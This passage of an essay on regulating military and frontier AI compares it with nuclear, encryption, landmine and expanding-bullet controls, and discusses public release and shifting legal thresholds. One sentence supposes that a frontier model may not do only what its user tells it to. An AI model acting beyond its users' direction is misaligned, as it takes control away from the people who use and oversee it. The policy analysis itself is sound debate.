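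Nuclear controls also depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. They cite encryption as a precedent. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act. But too many people had legitimate uses for encryption for the government to keep treating it as a weapon. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

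The encryption comparison is a serious warning for anyone who wants to ban a class of AI models. Such models have civilian uses, including in hospitals, that landmines never had. Earlier campaigns were also helped by a distinctive injury, a clear boundary around the weapon and low military value, and frontier AI has none of these. The comparison is limited, however, because encryption software does only what its user tells it to, while a frontier model may not.

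Private development and public release change who can start the debate. Legislators didn't have to approve a budget for ChatGPT and military lawyers didn't have to review it, so officials did not have most of the chances they usually get to question a weapon before its first use. But anyone can examine a publicly released model and publish what they find, which was never possible with a CIA drone. The makers can also raise objections, as Anthropic did, whereas General Atomics wanted its aircraft armed from the start.

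What counts as frontier AI also changes. An expanding bullet is the same object today as in 1899, so a rule that describes it still works. But within a year or so, anyone may be able to download a model that can do what today's frontier models can. A law with a fixed threshold will gradually cover ordinary products, while a law that raises its threshold as the frontier advances will stop covering models as dangerous as those it was written for. Rules on particular uses, such as choosing targets, stay relevant longer because the use is the same whichever model an army buys.
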